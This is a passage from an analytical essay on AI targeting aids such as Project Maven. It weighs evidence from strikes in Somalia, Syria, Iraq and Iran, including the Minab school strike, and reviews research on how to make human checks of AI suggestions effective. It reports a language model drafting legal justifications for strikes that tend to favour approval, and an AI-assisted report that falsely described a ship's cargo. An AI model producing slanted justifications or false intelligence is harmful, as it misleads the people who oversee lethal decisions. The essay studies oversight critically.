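Maven's software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed American special forces, in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. By then the United States had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, and other insurgents in the country for over a decade. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes there in the two years before the software arrived with those in the two years after. It uses data from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. The Intercept published the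 same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

The first three rows of this table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the analysis. The last row is calculated from those rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
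| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled. If the average had stayed at 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

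The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be due to chance. The difference is roughly six percentage points, with a standard error of about five, so it is too small to show that strikes had become more dangerous.

The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which can exaggerate deaths or miss them. It grades a report "fair" if at least two credible sources describe the harm and US forces were probably responsible, and "confirmed" if the military accepts responsibility. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 deaths in these two categories, apparently for the whole campaign, while the military had admitted five. Shabibi's two minimum figures total 104, which exceeds 91 even though they cover only four years, so they probably include less well supported reports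 or later revisions.

Other changes at the time could explain much of the increase. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted restrictions from the Obama years. Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the changes moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower levels of command. Shabibi acknowledges the new rules and also mentions greater use of private contractors. Looser rules would probably produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without AI.

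The timing supports this explanation. Amnesty International, in figures relayed by SpaceWar, counted 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, after the designation, and 47 in 2018. The 2017 figure alone was more than in the previous five years combined. The pace jumped to about 3.8 strikes a month eight months before Maven arrived, and hardly changed in Maven's first full year, when it averaged 3.9. It jumped again in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months, and Maven could have contributed to that increase.

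Shabibi's "before" period covers about 16 months under the old rules and eight under the new ones. Starting the comparison in April 2017 would test the software better, although it would include fewer strikes.

Maven may also have been little used at first. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the early version, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet", according to Lawfare's review of her book. Some of the strikes in the "after" period probably took place while the software was switched off. Its use grew during 2018 to more than 60 sites worldwide.

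One detail in Manson's reporting suggests that conditions in Somalia were poor for careful use. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. Manson writes that mistakes there carried lower operational risks, presumably for the Americans. By her account, the first models' accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was at times below 10 per cent, but this may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained those models on thousands of hours of video from there.

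Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. That caution is right, and the analysis is weak evidence that Maven increased civilian harm. The Intercept's headline is accurate about the order of events, but it can easily leave readers thinking the evidence is stronger than it is.

### Barisha, 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. According to Manson's book, as Shabibi relays it, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

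The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, who were driving their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat home. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. He says the three were farm labourers on their way back from an olive press and had no weapons.

The public knows much more about what the troops did than about what the software did, because NPR sued the Pentagon for its confidential 2020 report. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the sequence. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought militants moments earlier. It turned onto a road that led towards the compound and towards American soldiers about 344 metres away, and the troops watched it drive 165 metres. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the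 driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The van kept moving and the aircraft hit it. When the men inside fled, US forces fired at them again.

The military has always maintained that the men were combatants. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us and it was destroyed" (NPR, 2020). The Pentagon's 14-page review concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, according to *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, a Just Security article by a member of Airwars.

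The review gave little support for that conclusion. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested weapons in the van, but the reviewers could not determine what had exploded. Officials first said that someone in the van had fired at US helicopters, then withdrew the claim. An analyst recommended adding any intelligence that showed the men were combatants, but Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, found no record that anyone had done so. The reviewers apparently never contacted Barakat. His lawyers at the Zomia Center have receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the raid. The receipts don't prove what he was doing that night, but they fit his account. The military has published no comparable evidence for its own account.

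Central Command opened another review after NPR's reporting. The review was "nearing the end" in August 2024 and was supposed to settle whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi writes that the military never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, Maven detected a real vehicle, so this was not a false positive in the usual sense. The dispute is over whether the van was a threat, which people decided it was after watching for about a minute. Early detection should have given them more time to warn the driver, yet they fired the warning shots only seconds before the attack. An alert from a targeting program may have made the troops more inclined to see a threat, but no published evidence shows that it did.

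It isn't certain that Maven detected Barakat's van. Shabibi writes that the software found "a vehicle" as Barakat's was driving through the village, and McKenzie spoke of "one of the vehicles" that had shown hostile intent, so there may have been several. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in an online register of incidents, leaves out this doubt and describes the detection of a vehicle with Barakat and his friends inside. That is the most likely reading, but it rests on one book.

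### Iraq, February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three Americans in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away. His brother identified the remains.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation with The Independent, connects al-Rawi's death to Maven. The military has accepted that it killed a civilian, and Airwars identified him as al-Rawi. The US Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence to the family in January 2025. The link to AI rests on what Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in February 2024. She said that Maven's algorithms had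 helped to identify the targets of that month's strikes: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats."

Central Command gave Airwars conflicting answers about whether AI was used in the strike. A spokesperson first said that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. Both statements can be true only if the investigators had no records that would have shown the use of AI, in which case finding "no indication" is very little evidence that it wasn't used. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none has examined the technology used to choose the target.

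Airwars is therefore right to put a question mark in its title. AI probably helped prepare that night's strikes, but nobody has shown that it helped prepare this one, let alone that it made a mistake. If al-Rawi was a bystander, the software may still have identified the car correctly. Perhaps nobody noticed him, or he walked up after the last check.

If Central Command can't tell which strikes used AI, it can't compare how often strikes kill civilians with and without AI. It may already be possible to record which strikes used AI, because NGA, the agency in charge of Maven's work on imagery, has created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. A command could keep that label in the target's file until after the strike.

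### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which is within the CSIS estimate of 300 to 500.

Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that calls for an automatic pause after grave civilian harm. "Supported" could mean several things. Staff use Maven to view targets and pass on orders, so it could support a strike on a bridge that planners had chosen years before.

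Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, and that the language model Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A draft could help a military lawyer by listing the facts to check. It could also make approval easier than refusal, since a model asked to justify a strike tends to produce reasons for it. How much lawyers changed these drafts, or how often they rejected a strike, is not public.

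In March Central Command confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said that people made the final decisions on targets. There is no particular reason to doubt that this was the procedure, but the statement covers only human approval, not how long people looked, what they could see, or how many suggestions they turned down. The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes the Maven platform, declined to comment on how the platform performed in the war, according to Newsmax.

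The pace alone doesn't prove that the checks were poor. One person approving all the first day's targets in sequence would have had only 86 seconds for each, but many people worked in parallel, and planners had prepared some of the targets before the war. A target that analysts had studied for months might need only a short final check if somebody had looked at it recently.

People caught one serious error in that period, though only just in time. CNN reported in September 2026 that an intelligence report from US Special Operations Command, written partly with AI, had wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when further investigation showed that the claim was false. The error apparently came to light because somebody went back to the evidence.

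### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The exact death toll is uncertain, but the accounts agree on its scale and that most of the victims were children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them younger than 12. Newsmax relays an Iranian statement that uses the same number for children alone, saying the strike killed 168 children aged seven to 12. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports that more than 175 students and staff died and describes two successive strikes.

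The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media. Anyone who had checked how the site was being used could therefore have discovered that it was a school.

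The leading explanation is that the military used old data. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency intelligence that had not been updated to show the school. Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* reproduces part of an NPR interview in which the presenter also said that a preliminary military investigation had found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. At that time, the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played any part.

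In a letter of 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar request a few days earlier. On 24 March, Military Times reported that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation.

No public evidence shows that AI selected the school. Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the missile had almost certainly flown to coordinates somebody gave it. He has no inside knowledge of the strike, so his view is only an expert's guess.

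Outdated data doesn't rule out a fault in the software, however. The same former officials said the outdated data had been fed into Maven, which implies that the target passed through the platform. Maven may have ranked the building, assigned a weapon to it or presented it for approval without warning that the information was old. None of this would count as AI choosing the target, but an old entry could look as current on the screen as a new one. It is not known whether that happened in this case.

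The software may also have failed to reject the target. A program could have compared the coordinates with a register of schools, or warned that the latest assessment was ten years old. But the lack of such a warning would count as a malfunction only if the designers had intended Maven to give one. Maven's accuracy of about 60 per cent at recognising objects, which articles on the strike often cite, has little relevance because the mistake was about who was using the building. The software could have correctly recognised it as a building.

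To settle the matter, investigators would have to publish who created the entry and when, which programs processed it, what the people who approved it saw, and whether anyone compared the site with the military's list of protected places. An analyst who opened a recent picture and missed signs of a school would have failed differently from one who approved the entry without opening anything.

### The hearing of September 2026

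Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The official position throughout the year was that people remained in charge. Central Command said so in March, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg much the same in June.

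The witnesses and the officials could both be right, because the witnesses were talking about whether approval is effective and the officials about whether it takes place. The Minab strike supports the witnesses' point, whatever part AI played. If people made every final decision in the campaign, somebody approved the strike that hit the school, and the approval step did not prevent it. That person was not necessarily careless or too trusting of a machine, because they may have checked the entry against other records that were just as old.

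### Do these tools protect civilians?

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary includes no supporting data. Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Moore, who had no reason to play down Maven's advantages, told Bloomberg in discussing the strikes in Iraq that "the benefit that you get from algorithms is speed."

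Even so, better software could save lives, because people make serious errors without it. On 1 April 2018 an American strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child, among others. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records that Africa Command denied for a year that civilians had died before admitting it. The Intercept obtained a military investigation file on what appears to be the same strike. Americans in an operations centre had seen that their first missile had not killed everyone in a vehicle, and they fired another at what they took to be one survivor running away. There were two people, a woman named Luul and a child named Mariam. Software that counted people correctly, or recognised that one of them was very small, might have made the crew stop, but only if somebody had designed it to look for civilians and the crew had been willing to wait.

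Earlier detection could also have led to an earlier warning at Barisha, and an automatic comparison with public information could have identified the school in Minab. These benefits are plausible, but they come from using software to find reasons against a strike, whereas Maven's published achievements mostly concern finding more targets and attacking them faster. A force that uses the time it saves to strike more often may kill more civilians in total, even if each strike becomes safer.

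The Somali figures can neither support nor refute Palantir's claim, because they are consistent with Maven having either reduced or increased civilian deaths per strike. If looser rules alone had raised deaths per strike by 75 per cent and Maven had reduced them by 25 per cent, the result would be 0.39 × 1.75 × 0.75, or about 0.51, close to the 0.52 in the data. The result would be about the same if the rules had made no difference and Maven had raised deaths per strike by about a third.

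A fair test would compare strikes with and without AI in the same country, under the same rules and against similar targets. It would need a record of which strikes used the software and a reliable count of the dead. Central Command apparently could not supply such a record for the strike that killed al-Rawi. In Somalia, the count is becoming harder to obtain. Oladipo wrote in February 2026 that Africa Command had stopped giving casualty estimates to reporters, a change the command called temporary. By then, American forces had carried out 144 strikes in Somalia in about a year under Trump's second administration.

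## What makes a human check effective?

Dorsey (2025) points out in *Proportionality under Pressure* that human reviewers are only presumed to be able to correct a targeting program's mistakes. People often tolerate the mistakes because of this presumption. To correct a mistake, a reviewer needs time, evidence independent of the machine's, the skill to judge that evidence, and the freedom to say no. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, asks governments to provide similar things: training, time, authority and institutional support. Her list doesn't include independent evidence, but without it even a well-trained reviewer with plenty of time can't tell whether the machine's label is wrong.

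### Time

Suppose 20 reviewers each spend 12 hours a day checking suggestions, a total of 14,400 minutes. If the software produces 1,000 suggestions a day, they can spend an average of 14.4 minutes on each. At 5,000, the highest daily capacity claimed for American systems, that falls to 2.9 minutes. On Maven's busiest day of support for Ukraine, when it helped identify 267 possible targets, the same staff would have had 54 minutes for each.

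Real reviewers take breaks and have other duties, so these figures overstate the time they have. To keep 14.4 minutes for each of 5,000 suggestions, a command would need 100 reviewers, which would cancel much of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

A reviewer with 2.9 minutes can look at a picture and perhaps its date, but can't ask another unit whether a building is still a barracks and wait for the answer. In Gaza, tracing the phones of a building's residents could take more than an hour, and at one hour per target the 20 reviewers would get through only 240 targets a day. The checks that need outside information are therefore dropped first.

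Reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. If 800 of 1,000 suggestions need only two minutes each, the other 200 can have 64 minutes each. This is sensible as long as the 200 aren't chosen by the software's score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, so if suggestions were sorted by score, reviewers would spend the least time on the most confident mistakes. The age of the data and the number of people living nearby are probably better guides.

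Manson's artillery targeter, who clicked "accept" again and again, shows how speed can reduce a human check to very little. GZERO Media relays her account that the process is moving so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. But more time might not have helped the targeter much, because the screen gave few reasons for each suggestion.

### Evidence independent of the machine's

A reviewer who sees only the machine's image and label shares its errors. If the picture is three years old, the reviewer can't see what has changed since then either. If the object is a dark smudge labeled "launcher", the reviewer has little to go on except the label.

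The earlier example of a list with 900 true targets and 1,980 false positives shows how much this can matter. Suppose one reviewer opens the original video and a recent picture from another source, removes 80 per cent of the false positives and keeps 90 per cent of the true targets. Another reviewer has only the machine's image and label, removes 20 per cent of the false positives and keeps 98 per cent of the true targets. These percentages are also invented.

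| | True targets left | False positives left | Share of list that is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before review | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Reviewer with independent evidence | 810 | 396 | 67% |
| Reviewer with only the image and label | 882 | 1,584 | 36% |

Nearly two-thirds of the names the second reviewer approves are wrong. A commander who counted approvals might still prefer that reviewer, who approves 2,466 names and rejects only 18 true targets, while the first approves 1,206 and rejects 90. But even the first reviewer approves 396 people by mistake, far too many for a list of people to attack.

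A reviewer with separate evidence can still miss an error if they share an assumption with the developers. Anna Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), gives the example of software that uses people's gait to detect threats. It may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data. A reviewer who also finds that gait suspicious is likely to miss the mistake.

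Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found something similar in a public administration experiment, in which people decided on teachers' contracts with the help of an algorithm's scores. When the scores were low, participants were more inclined to dismiss teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than teachers with Dutch ones. They followed the algorithm more readily when it agreed with a stereotype. An analyst who already thinks of a district as hostile may likewise follow an algorithm more readily when it agrees with that view.

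An effective check also depends on whether the reviewer uses the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which users follow a machine without consulting readily available evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Putting the original video next to the label should reduce the weak form, but it won't do much to help an analyst who has watched the video and still believes the label, perhaps because they doubt their own reading of the video.

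### Skill

The clearest evidence about skill comes from medicine. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with software that suggested a category for each. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

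All of them had the original image. Experience more than doubled their accuracy when the software was wrong, but even the experts followed it or made another error more than half the time. Bond and colleagues found a similar pattern among 30 doctors who read heart traces. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from roughly 85 per cent in both groups to about 42 per cent among doctors training in cardiology and about 27 per cent among the others.

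The less experienced radiologists made more errors of commission, but errors of omission were about equally common in every group. In separate experiments, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a target the software had missed than noticing a false alarm. A skilled analyst may therefore be good at rejecting a wrongly flagged lorry but still overlook an unflagged minibus behind it.

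Reviewers of military targets need to know the place as well as the software. A reviewer who knows which pickups local farmers drive can reject a wrong label that a computer scientist would accept, and one who knows that the model fails in snow will check its output more carefully when there is snow. Reviewers also have to judge the numbers they are given. Dorsey warns that software may reduce the legal weighing of civilian harm against military advantage to a calculation. An estimate that ten people are in a building looks like a fact to a reviewer who doesn't know that it came from counting phones across the district.

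These skills can fade when people use the tools they are supposed to check. Dratsch and colleagues raise this risk for radiologists, and an analyst who only approves suggestions gets no practice at finding targets unaided. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that generations of officers learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they were told. Officers who believe the system has already cross-checked everything may never learn to do so.

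### Freedom to say no

A reviewer who isn't free to refuse can find a mistake and still be unable to stop the attack. An officer on the USS Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the ship shot it down anyway. In the Israeli units that reportedly treated a listing in Lavender as enough to justify an attack, an analyst who asked for more evidence would have been questioning a decision that superiors had already made.

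Pressure can also come from the screen's design. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, a hurried reviewer who is unsure has a reason to approve. A command could ask for a short reason in both cases. It also has to decide what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. Holding the item until someone approves it protects the people at the target while the reviewer is unsure, whereas letting it proceed unless somebody objects exposes them to attack.

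Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also expect pressure from leaders. Leaders who see how quickly a tool moves information may underestimate how much time and how many people a complex judgement needs. A reviewer can't resist that pressure alone, because refusing to hurry makes the queue longer. In practice, a reviewer who is free to say no must also be free to say "not yet" and request another drone flight over the site.

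### Changing what the reviewer sees

Romeo and Conti's review contains much evidence about possible remedies, but most of it comes from fields such as medicine, hiring and public administration. It helps identify which remedies are worth testing in targeting, but is weaker evidence of how large their effects would be there.

The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Agudo and colleagues had people assess whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw the software's assessment before judging the case were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before taking advice about ingredients, for example by having them decide first or wait. When the advice was wrong, people using these designs followed it less than those given a simple explanation or a statement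 of uncertainty. They also liked these designs less, which could make the designs unpopular with busy targeting staff.

Having reviewers judge before they see the software's answer has drawbacks. When Cabitza and colleagues tested both orders with radiologists and cardiologists, the doctors diagnosed more accurately if they saw the software's advice before judging, though it also drew them towards the software's errors. Some doctors who judged first clung to their original answer, while others trusted the software too much after its answer matched theirs. In targeting, the method can work only after the software has searched, because nobody can examine 100,000 people beforehand. But reviewers could then see a location without the software's label and say what is there.

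The evidence for showing uncertainty is weaker. Several medical researchers recommend it, but in the ingredient experiment it protected people from wrong advice less well than making them think first.

The age of the data is more dependable than a confidence score because it is a fact about the evidence and doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The school in Minab is a strong argument for showing reviewers that age, although one case can't establish how often they would act on it. The screen would have to show when somebody last observed the site. If it showed when the entry was last edited, a spelling correction made yesterday would make a ten-year-old observation look new.

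*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people given AI advice alone. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

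An average can hide how people perform when the machine is wrong, which is when a check matters most. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists heatmaps showing the areas behind the software's conclusion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the software was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists neglected the areas that weren't highlighted. A yellow box around a vehicle could easily have the same effect.

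In experiments with maze puzzles, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI under some conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation is most useful when it makes a hard task easier to check. A link to the original intercept would help a targeting analyst check the AI's output more than a paragraph on why a truck looks military, which mostly gives the analyst reasons to agree.

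### Training and testing reviewers

Telling people about specific errors seems to help. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Participants who learned that the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make more accurate decisions. Reminding participants of their responsibility made no significant difference. This suggests that armies won't get more thorough checks just by stressing, as they often do, that the person who approves a strike is answerable for it.

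The order of training matters too. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A course that opens with an impressive demonstration may therefore lead reviewers to rely on the system too much, and one that opens with a string of failures may produce algorithm aversion.

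Knowledge of the subject protected people in several studies, including one of 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds. Tatasciore and Loft found that general feedback about trust did not help 160 students who managed simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles, one of the closest tasks in the review to military work.

A command could also plant errors among the real suggestions and count how many each reviewer catches. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. With two planted errors a shift and five shifts a week, a reviewer would see 50 in five weeks. A reviewer who caught 40 would have an estimated catch rate of 80 per cent, give or take about 11 percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, such as an outdated entry or a phone that a militant had given to his brother. The command would also need a reliable way to remove them before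 they could lead to an attack.

Reviewers rarely learn about mistakes, and ordinary experience makes this problem worse. Testing reviewers with planted errors would address it. Kupfer and colleagues' results suggest that knowing about the tests could make people more careful. But this evidence is indirect, and reviewers might learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

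### Second reviewers, audits and limits on pace

Suppose a second reviewer checked the 810 true targets and 396 false positives that the first reviewer left on the list. If the second reviewer were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 729 true targets and 79 false positives would remain, so 90 per cent of the list would be right. This would take 1,206 more reviews and lose another 81 true targets. To keep the mistakes independent, the second reviewer should use different sources where possible and shouldn't know what the first decided.

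Rejection rates are easy to audit because the computer can record every decision. In the example, the reviewer with independent evidence rejects 58 per cent of the software's list, and the one with only the label rejects 14 per cent. A low rate is a warning when other tests show that the software is often wrong. But someone who rejected 58 per cent of the names at random would match the good reviewer's rate and leave a list that was still only 31 per cent correct.

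Auditors therefore have to re-examine a sample of both approvals and rejections, preferably with evidence the reviewer didn't have. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that allows independent review, so that armed forces aren't alone in examining their own records. She doesn't report a trial of this proposal. A command can use logs to identify reviewers who are hurrying, but logs alone won't make those reviewers more careful.

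Some experimental evidence supports limiting the pace of decisions. Cao and colleagues found that people followed an AI suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and that more time to look at the problem beforehand made people trust their own judgement more. The effect depended on the task, and people resisted the suggestions better in spatial puzzles than when estimating quantities. Greipl considers time requirements helpful but unlikely to be sufficient, which fits the results of the robot experiments.

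A useful daily limit on suggestions would be based on how long a proper check takes. If it takes 30 minutes, the 20 reviewers can do 480 a day, and any further suggestions wait until the next day. A minimum viewing time would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't ensure that reviewers use the time to check. Some real targets will escape under a cap, so commanders would need a separate procedure for urgent threats, with a definition of "urgent" narrow enough to keep routine suggestions out of it.

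### Checks for drones

When a drone may lose its link, the person supervising it has to do most of the checking beforehand and leave instructions for what it should do if that happens. Three kinds of instruction or warning could help, although the reasons for thinking so come more from how navigation works than from published trials.

The first is a warning when two position estimates disagree. Suppose the satellite receiver reports an expected error of 10 metres and the camera match reports 20. Their combined expected error is √(10² + 20²), or about 22 metres, so a disagreement of 300 metres almost certainly means that one of them is wrong. The operator doesn't know which, but has a reason to compare the picture with the map. After ten minutes on cheap motion sensors alone, the drone's position estimate may be off by 1.8 kilometres, so a 300-metre disagreement would not show that anything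 was wrong. The warning therefore works best on a drone that gets frequent position fixes.

An effective check also has to catch the operator's attention. Romeo and Conti cite a drone-control simulation by Alami and colleagues to support the idea that people may over-rely on automation to save mental effort, not only because they trust it too much. Adding a number to the corner of a crowded screen would do little to help an operator who is saving effort. A constant alarm would be no better, because operators would learn to dismiss it.

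An area limit bars a drone from flying or attacking outside a zone that planners have set. But the drone applies the limit to its estimated position. If false signals push it five kilometres west while its computer shows it on course, it can cross a border without triggering the limit. To keep a drone at least 10 kilometres from a border when its estimated position may be wrong by five, planners therefore have to turn it back when its estimated distance from the border is 15 kilometres.

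Once the link fails, abort rules replace the operator's ability to call off the attack. The drone could break off if it loses the marked object, if its position becomes too uncertain, or if too much time has passed since the operator last saw the picture. At 100 kilometres an hour, a 15-second limit would allow an attack from about 400 metres but cancel one from two kilometres. A jammer could exploit this limit, but much less than a rule that cancels every attack when the link fails. Planners also have to choose where a drone goes after aborting, because one that drops may land on a house.

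### Can well-checked targeting still increase destruction?

All of these remedies aim to keep wrong targets off the list. The Israeli legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky are also concerned about restraint towards targets that belong on it. In an essay on autonomous weapons, they accept that such systems might one day comply with the law of war, but their concern would remain even then.

Shereshevsky argues that the law of war never obliges an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and attack everything the law allowed. In his example, a human process finds 100 lawful targets a year, while decision-support software finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. An army that struck them all could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule.

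Even with better checks, total civilian harm can rise if the army strikes more often. If the checks halve the average harm per strike but the army strikes ten times as often, total harm is five times as high. With that many strikes, harm per strike would have to fall by 90 per cent to keep total harm level.

One could reply that commanders set the pace. Software can suggest 50 targets a day, but a person has to order each attack and may decline. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly write that staff planning ammunition deliveries could use the hours AI saves either to react faster or to review plans and consider alternatives for longer. Much of the evidence from Gaza supports this reply, since no program required commanders to loosen the limits on civilian deaths or ask for more targets.

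The reply is right about who is responsible, but it doesn't fully answer the argument, because commanders choose among the options they have. Without new names, the Israeli air force would have had to slow down once its target bank ran low, or attack with less information about who was there. Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument is theoretical and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy less without these tools or would still attack as widely as human capacity allowed.

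One response he and Shany explore is a stricter limit on civilian harm in strikes that use decision support. The law could presume such a strike illegal above a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, or allow it only against high-value targets. He notes that "high value" is hard to define, and that the rule might encourage the other side to hide its forces among civilians. Officers might also treat a fixed number as an allowance, as some apparently did with the Israeli limits. The rule would require a record of which strikes used the software.

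### Using AI for questions other than finding targets

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose using decision support elsewhere in military staffs. One of their two examples is ammunition supply. Artillery units report how much ammunition they have left, often incompletely and inaccurately, and staff then arrange deliveries by phone, email and chat. Software could keep a draft order up to date and plan the delivery routes, much as parcel companies do, for an officer to review.

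The CSET paper's other example is the schedule for air operations, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the missions. Planners have to match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and one late change can upset the whole plan. The paper predicts that software will produce a new allocation in minutes, leaving people a few hours to review and revise it. It proposes that experienced staff still choose the weapons and plan each mission in detail.

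Mistakes in such work are usually easier to catch than a wrong name on a target list. A program can detect when two aircraft are booked on the same tanker at once, and an artillery battery soon knows if its shells haven't been delivered. Better record-keeping could also protect civilians directly. Staff now keep target lists in separate spreadsheets, so one planner may move a site to the no-strike list while another works from an old copy that still shows it as a target. A single shared list would reduce that risk.

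The proposals in *Beyond Targeting* are closer to targeting than its title suggests. The paper recommends AI for the air schedule, including the stage in which staff develop, nominate and rank targets. It also covers ammunition, partly because artillery units that find targets faster with Maven will soon run out of shells. At present that shortage limits how many targets an army can attack, however many its software identifies. If an army fixed its supply of shells before its review of targets, it would fire more shells at targets that were chosen no more accurately.

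## Which rules require a human check, and do they cover analysis tools?

The law of armed conflict requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, whether software or a colleague suggested it. Nearly all the more specific rules on human control, both existing and under discussion, concern autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems mostly fall outside these rules because a person formally makes the decision.

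### The law of armed conflict

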